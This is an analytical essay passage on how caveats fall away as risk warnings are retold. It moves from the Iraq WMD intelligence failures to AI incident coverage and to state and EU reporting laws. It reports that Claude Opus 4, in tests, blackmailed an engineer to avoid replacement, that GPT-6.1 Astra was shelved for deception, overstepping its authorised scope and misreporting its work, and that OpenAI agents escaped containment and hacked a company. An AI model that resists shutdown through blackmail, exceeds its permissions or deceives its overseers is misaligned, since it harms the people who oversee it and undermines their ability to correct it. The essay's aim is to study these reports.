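The only American official to meet Curveball before the war saw him in May 2000 and noticed that he had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service wrote that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, but that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting.

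In autumn 2002 Tyler Drumheller, the head of the CIA's European division, asked a BND representative about meeting Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the representative called Curveball "crazy" and possibly a fabricator. But according to Tenet's memoir, as reported by Prados, the representative later denied saying "fabricator" and remembered warning only that nobody could verify this single source. Drumheller passed the conversation on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

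That December, one of Drumheller's managers e-mailed colleagues that the CIA had been unable to vet Curveball, knew very little about him and suspected him of embellishing. She argued this at a heated meeting with a weapons analyst. The next day an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, wrote a summary. It opened the case for Curveball with "an exhaustive review" that had found him credible, and mentioned only later, in a question-and-answer section, that the Germans "may now be downgrading" their view of him.

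The summary also said that US contractors had replicated his laboratory design and that "it works". *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg investigated the claim and concluded that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings.

It is unclear where the warning stopped. Drumheller says he told McLaughlin in person and mentioned the problem to Tenet by phone the night before Powell's speech. McLaughlin remembers no such meeting, and Tenet says he and Drumheller did not discuss Curveball on the phone. The WMD Commission did not settle the dispute, but found that criticism of Curveball "grew less pointed" when put in writing and as it rose through the CIA. Nobody told Powell about the doubts over Curveball, though he had spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech.

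The claim about the laboratories became firmer and the warning about its source became softer as they passed through the same organisation. Neither a general tendency to exaggerate danger nor a general tendency to suppress bad news would explain both changes. Both messages moved towards what the weapons analysts already believed, as the mathematical chains with a shared prior would predict.

### One source counted as several

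Powell told the UN that other sources supported the eyewitness. Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose a reader initially sees a 50% chance that the laboratories exist, and each report is three times as likely if the laboratories exist as if they don't. One report raises the probability to 75%, and four independent reports raise it to 99%. If all four reports repeat the same man, the probability should stay at 75%. *False corroboration* is the mistake of counting one source as several because its claims arrive by several routes.

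The WMD Commission found that analysts usually could not tell from the CIA's documents whether a series of reports came from one person or several. Foreign intelligence services shared conclusions without naming their sources, so they could seem to confirm each other when they were relying on the same person. The CIA also withdrew three reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger after discovering that all three were based on the same forged documents.

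The supposed support for Curveball came from three other people, so it was mostly a different problem. But each had supplied only one report, compared with about a hundred from Curveball, and two of them soon turned out not to support his account. One withdrew his story after the invasion. The other had come to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, and had described mobile research laboratories, not production units.

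A DIA officer who questioned this man thought that somebody had coached him and that he had embellished much of his story. The DIA still sent out his report, describing him as "considered reliable". In May 2002 it issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it didn't withdraw the report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise that the report was his. By July they were using the report again, and it ended up in the October estimate and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended the meetings on the speech but did not realise that this material came from the same man.

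An AI company that retracts a test result could have the same trouble if earlier summaries keep circulating. The correction needs to reach everyone who has the original claim, and should preferably appear in the same document as that claim.

Analysts also counted the same evidence twice, once for biological weapons and again for chemical ones. One chemical weapons specialist told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had little in the way of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons then pushed them back, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. A reader who saw confident judgments about both would not know that the chemical judgment rested partly on the biological one.

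The Commission calls this *layering*, which means building one judgment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty. The doubts compound, so a conclusion that needs three steps, each 80% likely if the previous ones are right, is only 51% likely. Someone who treats the first two steps as settled will put it at 80%.

### Shorter versions and public versions

Some caveats disappeared inside the classified estimate itself. Its summary, the Key Judgments, stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". The Senate Intelligence Committee found that in the section on biological weapons, the analysts had written only "We assess that Iraq has some BW agent", meaning germs or toxins that are not yet a weapon. A CIA analyst later told the Committee that the summary's sentence should have included "we assess" too.

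The full estimate was 90 pages long, which encouraged people to read only the summary. On page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, the agencies admitted that they knew even less about the programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War.

The public version, a White Paper released the same month, removed more of the doubt:

| Classified estimate | Public White Paper |
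|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes | "Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes |
| "little specific information" on chemical stocks, which were probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Energy and State Department experts dispute that aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium | "some" specialists believe the tubes were for conventional weapons |
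| Air Force intelligence disputes that Iraq's drones were mainly for spreading chemical or biological agents | No mention of the dispute |

The Energy Department employed the government's leading experts on uranium enrichment, so replacing its name with "some" hid the strength of the objection. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

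However, officials had started the White Paper in May 2002 at the White House's request, months before a senator asked for the classified estimate, so it was not simply a shortened copy. According to the WMD Commission, phrases such as "we assess" disappeared from the Key Judgments when officials tried to make the two papers match. The agencies also had less than a month to produce an estimate that would normally take several months.

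Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which brings together the intelligence agencies' assessments, produced a paper on 9 September 2002. Fifteen days later, the government published its dossier on Iraq's weapons, which omitted several of the JIC's caveats, according to Salon (2004). The JIC had written that production of the nerve agents sarin and VX would depend heavily on hidden stocks of ingredients, and that there was little evidence of where Iraq might produce chemical or biological agents. It had also written that a site at Habbaniyah could support production of the poison ricin, "although there is no evidence that Iraq is currently doing so".

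The dossier claimed that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The Arms Control Association reports that Butler's committee thought the claim needed significant clarification. As printed, the claim encouraged suspicion that the drafters had chosen it because it was eye-catching.

The Independent reported that Butler's committee also criticised the decision to publish the dossier in the JIC's name, because the JIC's authority led people to place more weight on the intelligence "than it could bear". The JIC has since changed its own papers. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a chapter from a later British inquiry, quotes a witness who explained that every front page now has a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. This puts the caveats next to the main conclusions, where they are harder to miss.

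### The President's daily briefs

US intelligence agencies also sent President George W. Bush a set of short articles every morning. The White House refused to show them to the Senate Intelligence Committee, but the WMD Commission saw a limited selection. The commission found the same faults as in the longer papers, "only in a magnified manner". The articles often gave no sign of uncertainty and attributed claims to multiple sources when they relied heavily on one. Some titles were more alarming than the articles.

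Repetition made this worse, because a series of articles on one topic gave an impression of growing evidence even when they all came from the same source. If an official asked a follow-up question, the answer often went out as another article, which could make the subject look more important to other readers. The agencies made a similar mistake with satellite images. They more than doubled their coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and analysts who did not know this took some of the extra activity in the images as a sign that Iraq was doing more.

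### What does "probably" mean?

Intelligence analysts had known for decades that readers misunderstand words for probability. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, described the problem in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 he and his colleagues had written that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A State Department official had assumed much lower odds and was startled to learn that Kent meant about 65 to 35 in favour. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

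Kent proposed giving each phrase a numerical range. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" 75%, give or take about 12, and "chances about even" 50%, give or take about 10. Many of his colleagues resisted, and the agencies did not adopt the scheme consistently.

Later evidence supports him. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the former CIA officer Richards Heuer describes a test in which 23 NATO officers put percentages on phrases like these. They largely agreed on "better than even" but disagreed widely on most of the others. In a 2009 experiment by David Budescu and colleagues, readers put figures on phrases used by the UN's climate panel, such as "very likely" for a probability above 90%. Their figures were too close to 50%, even when they could consult the panel's definitions. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase helped, as it did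 in a 2014 study in 24 countries.

Defining words like "probably" with numerical ranges would have solved only part of the problem with Iraq. If readers tend to interpret such words as closer to 50%, they should have found the warnings less alarming than the analysts intended. But certainty about Iraq grew, partly because writers left these words out, and a range cannot help when the word it explains is missing.

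Readers also can't tell from a probability how good the evidence is. In December 2001, US analysts wrote that "chances are even" that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme. A chart listed the range as 40–60%, the same as Kent's, and the quality of the information as "poor". Without that rating, a reader might mistake what was nearly a guess for a careful weighing of evidence.

Other words were ambiguous in ways that percentages could not fix. The 2002 estimate described Curveball as a defector "deemed credible" by the agencies. The WMD Commission believes the analysts meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought the agencies trusted him. Someone who calls an AI system's dangerous behaviour "credible" or "plausible" should therefore say whether they have seen it happen.

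### Did politicians put pressure on the analysts?

The inquiries agreed that leaders had not ordered analysts to change their conclusions, but they disagreed about what else counted as pressure. The WMD Commission found no evidence that analysts changed a judgment for political reasons, but it found that they worked in a climate where war seemed inevitable and that some CIA managers rewarded the accepted view and discouraged other views. One Energy Department analyst said that his department "did not want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

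These findings rely heavily on what the analysts said about themselves, and people may not notice, or admit, that they have adjusted their views to suit a superior. The Commission also had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*.

In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee likewise found no evidence of coercion, although three of its Democratic members objected that the report did not fully explain the pressure on analysts. The committee left the administration's public statements to a later phase of its inquiry. Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reports that this phase found several of the administration's specific claims unsupported by the intelligence available at the time.

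Butler's committee found "no evidence of deliberate distortion or of culpable negligence", PBS (2004) reported, although it thought that writing the dossier had strained the JIC's neutrality. A later inquiry under Sir John Chilcot agreed that the prime minister's office had not improperly influenced the dossier's main text. But The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war* explains that the inquiry criticised the foreword, where Tony Blair called Iraq a "current and serious threat". This reflected his own beliefs, not the JIC's view.

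A stake in the outcome can therefore influence a message without anyone giving an order. The last person in the chain can also add certainty that nobody earlier in it expressed.

### Wrong before anyone passed it on

Powell would have given the UN a false account even if everyone in the chain had passed on Curveball's story perfectly. He would have known that the claim relied on one man whom the CIA had never questioned, but he would not have known that the man was lying.

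The WMD Commission blamed the analysts' assumptions more than the way they passed on their findings. Iraq had hidden large weapons programmes before 1991, so it was reasonable to suspect that it was doing so again. But the suspicion hardened until analysts required proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. One CIA memorandum said that UN inspectors' "years of fruitless searches" for the mobile laboratories "indicate they are well hidden". On that reasoning, a failed search supports the belief just as a successful one would, so no search can correct it.

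The analysis of the aluminium tubes was also wrong. Most agencies believed Iraq wanted them for enriching uranium, although the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. The army analysts whom the CIA relied on for rocket expertise judged the tubes' specifications too precise for rockets. They did not know what specifications comparable Iraqi, Italian or American rockets required.

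The agencies' agreement on the nuclear programme was also weaker than it looked. The CIA thought Iraq was rebuilding the programme, but said it would not have reached this conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department thought the tubes were for something else, but that Iraq's other activities were enough to show it was rebuilding. Someone who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view of everything else would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The estimate counted both agencies as supporting the same conclusion.

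New evidence finally exposed Curveball. CIA analysts who went to Iraq after the invasion learned that he had lost his job there in 1995, the year he said the secret project began. Travel records showed that he had been abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a weapons site. In March 2004 the CIA questioned him for the first time, and he could not explain how the mobile laboratories he had described could have driven in and out of a site where satellite images showed a six-foot wall in the way. Two foreign intelligence services had pointed out the wall in 2001, but analysts suggested at the time that it might be a temporary structure put up to deceive them.

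## Three AI risk stories followed from source to headline

Curveball's story about mobile laboratories lasted about four years before the CIA disproved it. In 2023 an American colonel told a London conference about an AI drone that killed its operator, but withdrew the story within ten days. Both stories were wrong before anyone passed them on. Two later stories, about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, began with real tests.

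These three stories show that warnings about AI can change as people retell them, but not how often this happens. All three became famous, perhaps partly because people retold them so dramatically. Nobody would bother to trace a dull retelling of an obscure test. The stories also reached the public mostly through journalists, who compete for readers and can often phone the source. Someone who summarises an incident for a regulator has different reasons to exaggerate it or play it down. There seems to be no systematic study of how people summarise AI incident records or *system cards*, the safety reports that companies publish with new models.

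### The drone that killed its operator

On 23 and 24 May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference on the future of military aircraft. The roughly 70 speakers included Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. The society published a summary by Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. The programmer Willison (2023) copied its most striking passage onto his blog on 1 June.

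That passage describes "one simulated test" in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human gave the final yes or no. In its account, the drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred outcome, decided that the human's refusals were getting in the way, and attacked the operator in the simulation.

Hamilton's own words were just as definite. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes him as saying "We trained the system" not to kill the operator, by taking points away if it did. In his account, the drone then destroyed the communication tower the operator used to control it. If these quotations are accurate, Robinson and Bridgewater summarised him faithfully.

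On 2 June the society added a notice to its summary. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force had never run it. The most important caveat was therefore lost at the first link in the chain, when Hamilton described a hypothetical event as one that had happened.

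By then, other writers had made further changes. The defence site TWZ left the word "simulated" out of its headline, *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test*. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* added that the drone "decided it would be more efficient" to remove the operator than to wait for approval. This new motive, like the accident that one of Allport and Postman's participants added to the subway scene, is a guess that sounds like an explanation. PC Gamer later changed its headline to *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, but the page's web address still contains an earlier version, in which the operator would not let the drone "kill everything it wanted to".

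| Version | What it called the event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton's later explanation | A thought experiment | – |
| Robinson and Bridgewater, before the notice | "One simulated test" | An imagined outcome became a result |
| TWZ's headline | An "Air Force test" | "Simulated" disappeared |
| Defence Connect | A test | The drone wanted to be efficient |
| PC Gamer's web address | An Air Force simulation | The drone wanted to kill more than missile sites |

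The signal could hardly rise, because everything in the original passage about the drone's behaviour was already alarming. Later versions changed the kind of event described and the goal attributed to the drone, but a count of negative and positive statements does not capture either change.

### How far the correction went

The society put its correction on the same page as the claim. TWZ, PC Gamer and Willison did the same, so anyone who opens those pages now will see it. By contrast, analysts had to remember the DIA's notice about its fabricator and match it to the right report. TWZ did introduce a small error by attributing the correction to the "Royal Aerospace Society".

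The correction was less likely to reach people who had seen the story elsewhere, because a publisher who corrects an article may have no control over copies of it. Full Fact checked a tweet containing a screenshot of the summary, which could not be updated. PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* dealt with versions on Instagram, where the claim was still circulating on 5 June, three days after the society's notice. Another early version, DP Tribune's *US military AI drone simulation kills operator*, was on a site that republishes other outlets' stories.

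No one seems to have measured how many of the original readers saw the correction. The examples show only that several publishers acted quickly, and publishers that correct their stories prominently may be easier to find than those that don't.

Retelling changed the correction too. Hamilton had said, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", because the outcome was plausible anyway. PC Gamer's new headline included only the first half of this sentence. The article gave the full quotation, but placed it below the line "The robots aren't turning against us just yet." A reader who saw only the headline could conclude there had never been anything to worry about.

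The Daily Beast, reporting the same statement, cast doubt on it instead. Its headline was *Air Force now claims its simulated AI drone didn't try to kill anyone*, and the article described Hamilton as "backtracking", which suggests that the first version might have been true. A single retelling could therefore polarise readers, leaving one group reassured and another suspicious of a cover-up.

Later writers can restore a dropped caveat, but only if they know it existed. A later magazine feature, *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, was more careful. In the version that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Hamilton "seemed to describe" a disturbing simulation.

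### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmailed engineer

Two years later, a real test produced something close to what Hamilton had described. Anthropic reported the result in the system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and could read some of the company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The instructions told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

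Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did this in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values as Claude, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values. Earlier models also tried blackmail, but less often.

Anthropic also reported that its researchers had designed the scenario so that Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When Claude had more choices, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision.

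TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Neither headline mentioned a test, so a reader might have thought Claude had blackmailed real engineers. Both articles explained the fictional set-up and Claude's lack of other options, and reported that Claude preferred to plead for its survival.

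On 5 June 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, retold the result in an essay in *The New York Times*. He was arguing against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, so his intended audience included legislators. He asked readers to imagine a bot that threatens to expose their affair, then told them, "This scenario isn't fiction." Soon afterwards he explained that Claude had not done this in the real world, complained about misleading headlines and described the test as a deliberately extreme experiment. But he left out how often Claude made the threat and that it had no better option.

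| Version | How often | An artificial test | No better option | Preferred to plead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | 84% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TechCrunch's article | 84% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BBC's article | "Often" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both headlines | – | – | – | – |
| Amodei's essay | – | Yes | – | – |

The articles preserved the caveats better than we would expect from the experiments on chains. One reason may be that both journalists could read the system card, so neither was relying on someone else's summary. Most of the change came between each article and its headline. A headline has no room for four conditions, but the words "in test" would have fit. As in British health news, readers who stop at the opening can get a stronger claim than the article supports.

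The 84% figure is accurate, but someone who remembers only the number may take it as the chance that Claude will blackmail anyone who tries to replace it. It applies to an assistant with access to compromising emails, a reason to think about its own goals and no other way to avoid replacement. Ordinary users would rarely create all of these conditions at once. However, the 84% came from the version where the new system shared Claude's values, and Anthropic found a higher rate when their values differed.

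Calling the result "only a test" can also mislead. In June 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. They asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether its situation was real. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The researchers did not control whether Claude believed the situation was real, so the difference may have another cause. But the result does not support the idea that Claude behaved badly because it knew nobody could get hurt.

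The same study showed that other companies' models had the problem too. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both chose blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The May headlines could not have included this, but anyone who now cites the original finding as evidence about one company's model omits important context.

Later models did much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reported almost no blackmail in such scenarios, although that model was also better at recognising artificial tests. Anthropic has replaced Claude Opus 4 several times, so a briefing that quoted its 84% blackmail rate today without a date would give a false picture of current models, even though the number is accurate.

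### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, soon after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had cancelled the release. OpenAI has published no test report to compare with the news coverage, so the closest thing to an original source is a statement by Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems.

*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the main sentence in full. Jain said that the model had "improved on axes such as model laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

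The last phrase is mild enough to describe a model that writes confusing progress reports. The *Journal*'s account was blunter. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* summarises it as reporting "higher levels of deception" than in the previous model, including cases where the new model did not accurately disclose what it had done. The two accounts probably describe the same results.

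Reuters first attributed the story to the *Journal*, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) kept that attribution by adding ": Report" to its headline. OpenAI then confirmed the decision to Reuters. A few days later, the Milwaukee Sun ran the same headline without "Report". Dropping the caveat was right in this case because OpenAI's confirmation had removed the doubt.

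Among the other headlines, CBS News's *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) stays close to Jain's tone and makes the decision sound like a short delay. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) includes only one of the two reasons. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) changes the kind of problem, since "security worries" suggests hackers rather than a model that exceeds its instructions. "Widespread" has no basis in Jain's statement or in the *Journal*'s account as others reported it.

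Gangwar (2026) used the strongest wording, in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The article supports the claims that the model lied, at least if a false report counts as a lie, and that it used apps without approval, but it doesn't mention cheating. Gangwar also wrote that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, whereas Jain had talked about what the model tells "the user". Misleading the people who test the model is more serious, because they may then approve it for release.

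The body of an article was often more accurate than its headline, as with Claude. Here is what four of them included:

| Article | Improvement on laziness | Both shortfalls | Misreporting described as | Earlier incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanciuc | Yes | Yes | More deceptive than the previous version | Listed |
| Milwaukee Sun | Yes | Yes | Higher levels of deception | Listed |
| IANS | No | Yes | Not giving an accurate account | Listed as separate |
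| Gangwar | No | Yes | Trying to hide the truth | Not mentioned |

All four kept both main findings, but fewer kept the favourable point about laziness. Jain's sentence makes one positive statement about the model and two negative ones, a signal of 0.67. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quoted only the part about the two shortfalls, which raises the signal to 1.00 although the quotation is accurate.

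Yet IANS, an Indian news agency, was otherwise the most careful of the four. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites in unintended ways, and IANS noted that nothing in the reports linked those incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc and Milwaukee Sun mentioned earlier incidents without this warning. Their statements may be true, but a reader could easily assume that OpenAI had cancelled the model responsible for the incidents.

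Some versions also dropped the comparison with the earlier model. The *Journal* reported "higher" levels of deception, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote "high" levels. A model can be more deceptive than its predecessor and still rarely deceive people. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, kept the comparison in the headline and explained that the model had done worse in two evaluations.

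Readers who see the comparison still need to know how well the predecessor did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so GPT-6.1 Astra could have done worse than GPT-6 Astra and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the four articles in the table gives a rate or a number of test runs that would show whether it did.

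These versions do not form a relay chain, because most of the headlines appeared within a day and many of the writers worked from the *Journal* or from Jain's statement rather than from each other. Seven of the versions get stronger over time, from CNA, Ray and CBS News on the first evening in America to Stanciuc, Gangwar, Moon and Hale the next day. This pattern could be chance rather than amplification, and Milwaukee Sun's mild version came out after all seven.

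*OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), from the automated website The Stochastic Parrot, made a broader comparison, using language models to compare 15 outlets a few hours after the news broke. It found no disagreement about the facts, but some outlets presented the cancellation as a sign that OpenAI's safety standards were working, and others as marketing before a possible sale of shares. This is a quick reading of one event, not a systematic study. Its opening summary also contradicts itself, stating that "All outlets report the cancellation" and then that right-leaning outlets had not yet covered it.

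Jain was speaking for a company that had good reason to describe the problem gently, so "how it communicates back to the user" may understate what the tests found, and the stronger versions may not all be exaggerations. Ray attributes the description "high levels of deception" to Jain rather than to the *Journal*. If that is correct, OpenAI had used similar language itself. Without the test results, nobody outside the company can tell how far the journalists strengthened the warning and how far they restored what Jain had left out.

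## The official route of an AI risk report, and how it differs from a laboratory chain

Laws in California and the European Union require the largest AI developers to tell officials something about the risks they find, and a New York law will do the same from 1 January 2027. In California, officials mostly receive summaries, and a legislator may see only a summary of those summaries.

### California's summaries and incident reports

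The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of *frontier models*, general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must result from the model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

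When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The developer writes both kinds of summary and can withhold the assessments they are based on.

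Incidents take another route, in which a developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. On the form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Developers can add caveats but are not prompted to.

The hypothetical evaluator's finding about the log would probably not count as an incident. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The other kinds of incident all involve actual harm. The finding would so reach officials only in a summary, if at all.

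In one real case that also fell below the threshold, OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said that SB 53 did not require a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). When no report is required, a warning may never enter the chain, and careful summarising later cannot make up for that.

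The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may forward incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) wrote that the reports "will be shared" with legislators and the Governor, although sharing them is optional.

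Legislators are guaranteed only an annual report, starting in 2027, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents. Anonymity may make developers more candid, but it could also mislead readers. If one developer files five reports about the same flaw, a total of five incidents might look like a problem across the industry. Analysts had the same difficulty with reports on Iraq. The office could prevent this misreading by stating how many developers and models the incidents involved.

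Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. But SB 53 gives nobody a specific right to see the unredacted information, so an official would need the developer's cooperation or a separate legal power, such as a subpoena.

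### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53, as the law firm DWT explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. From 2028 the department will send an anonymised annual report to the governor and legislative leaders.

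New York's department will have more control over what it receives than California's office does. The department can write its own rules, and developers need its agreement to send summaries less often than every three months. Both states may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead. New York would still get copies of those reports, but in California a developer might report only to the federal government.

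The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Most leading developers have signed the safety chapter of a code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused.

Under the code, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted Model Report, usually by the time the model goes on the market. The report includes evaluation results, random samples of the model's test inputs and outputs, and any available reports from outside evaluators. A published version can be a summary without the sensitive material. The Act also lets the Commission demand more documents and run its own tests on a model, whether or not the developer has signed the code.

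Here are the main routes, starting after the evaluator's own account:

| Route | Later versions | Access to the original |
|---|---|---|
| California, released model | Company assessment, published summary, briefing by a legislator's staff | No specific right to demand it |
| California, internal use | Company assessment, confidential summary, briefing within the state office | No specific right to demand it |
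| California, incident | Company report, annual report, briefing by a legislator's staff | Legislators see the company report only if officials forward it |
| New York, incident (from 2027) | Company report, annual report, briefing by a legislator's staff | Legislators see the company report only if officials forward it |
| EU, released model | Model Report, AI Office analysis, briefing for a senior official | The AI Office has the full report and can ask for more |

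Each route has three links on this count, but the staff briefings and the steps inside the company are assumptions. There may be four or five links if an executive or a lawyer also rewrites the text.

### Rules that may change

These routes may not last long. DWT notes that a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. An order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override one, and SB 53 states that it would then give way to federal law. A House draft from June would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft would also override state laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

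States are adding outside checks. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires large developers to have yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California enacted two laws in September, one on approving independent organisations to verify AI systems and the other creating a register of AI auditors by 2029. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended three measures that are not law: wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns.

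SB 53 follows the principle named in the title of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026): companies know most about their models, so they manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and the government checks their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But an official who has only the developer's summary has little to check it against. Ziosi and colleagues write that California needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

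### One risk report and its review

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026) is a useful example because an outside group published a review of it. The report assesses the risk that the model could cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes, for instance by secretly undermining safety research. It concludes that this risk is "very low but not negligible".

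In March, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with this conclusion but considered some of the supporting arguments too weak. It also warned that the model's ability to recognise tests might have made Anthropic's results less reliable.

A hurried writer could easily lose the most useful parts of this exchange. They could shorten "very low but not negligible" to "very low", and METR's review to "independent evaluators agreed", which is true but omits all of METR's doubts. SB 53 would permit an even shorter version, because it requires developers to summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement but not their conclusions. Under the EU code, the AI Office should get the evaluators' own reports where available.

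METR's review came out after Anthropic had released the model, so the published review could inform only later decisions. But anyone who reads both documents can see where the two organisations disagree, without relying on either one's account of the other.

### How the conditions compare

| Condition | Laboratory chains | Official route |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the message | Often speech or memory | Written text |
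| Length | Often about 10 people, or up to 100 steps for models | About 3 to 5 links |
| People | Mostly lay volunteers | Engineers, lawyers and officials |
| Original document | Usually unavailable | Available to some readers |
| Approval before sending | None | Usually managers and lawyers |
| Other channels | Usually none | Reviewers, whistleblowers and journalists |
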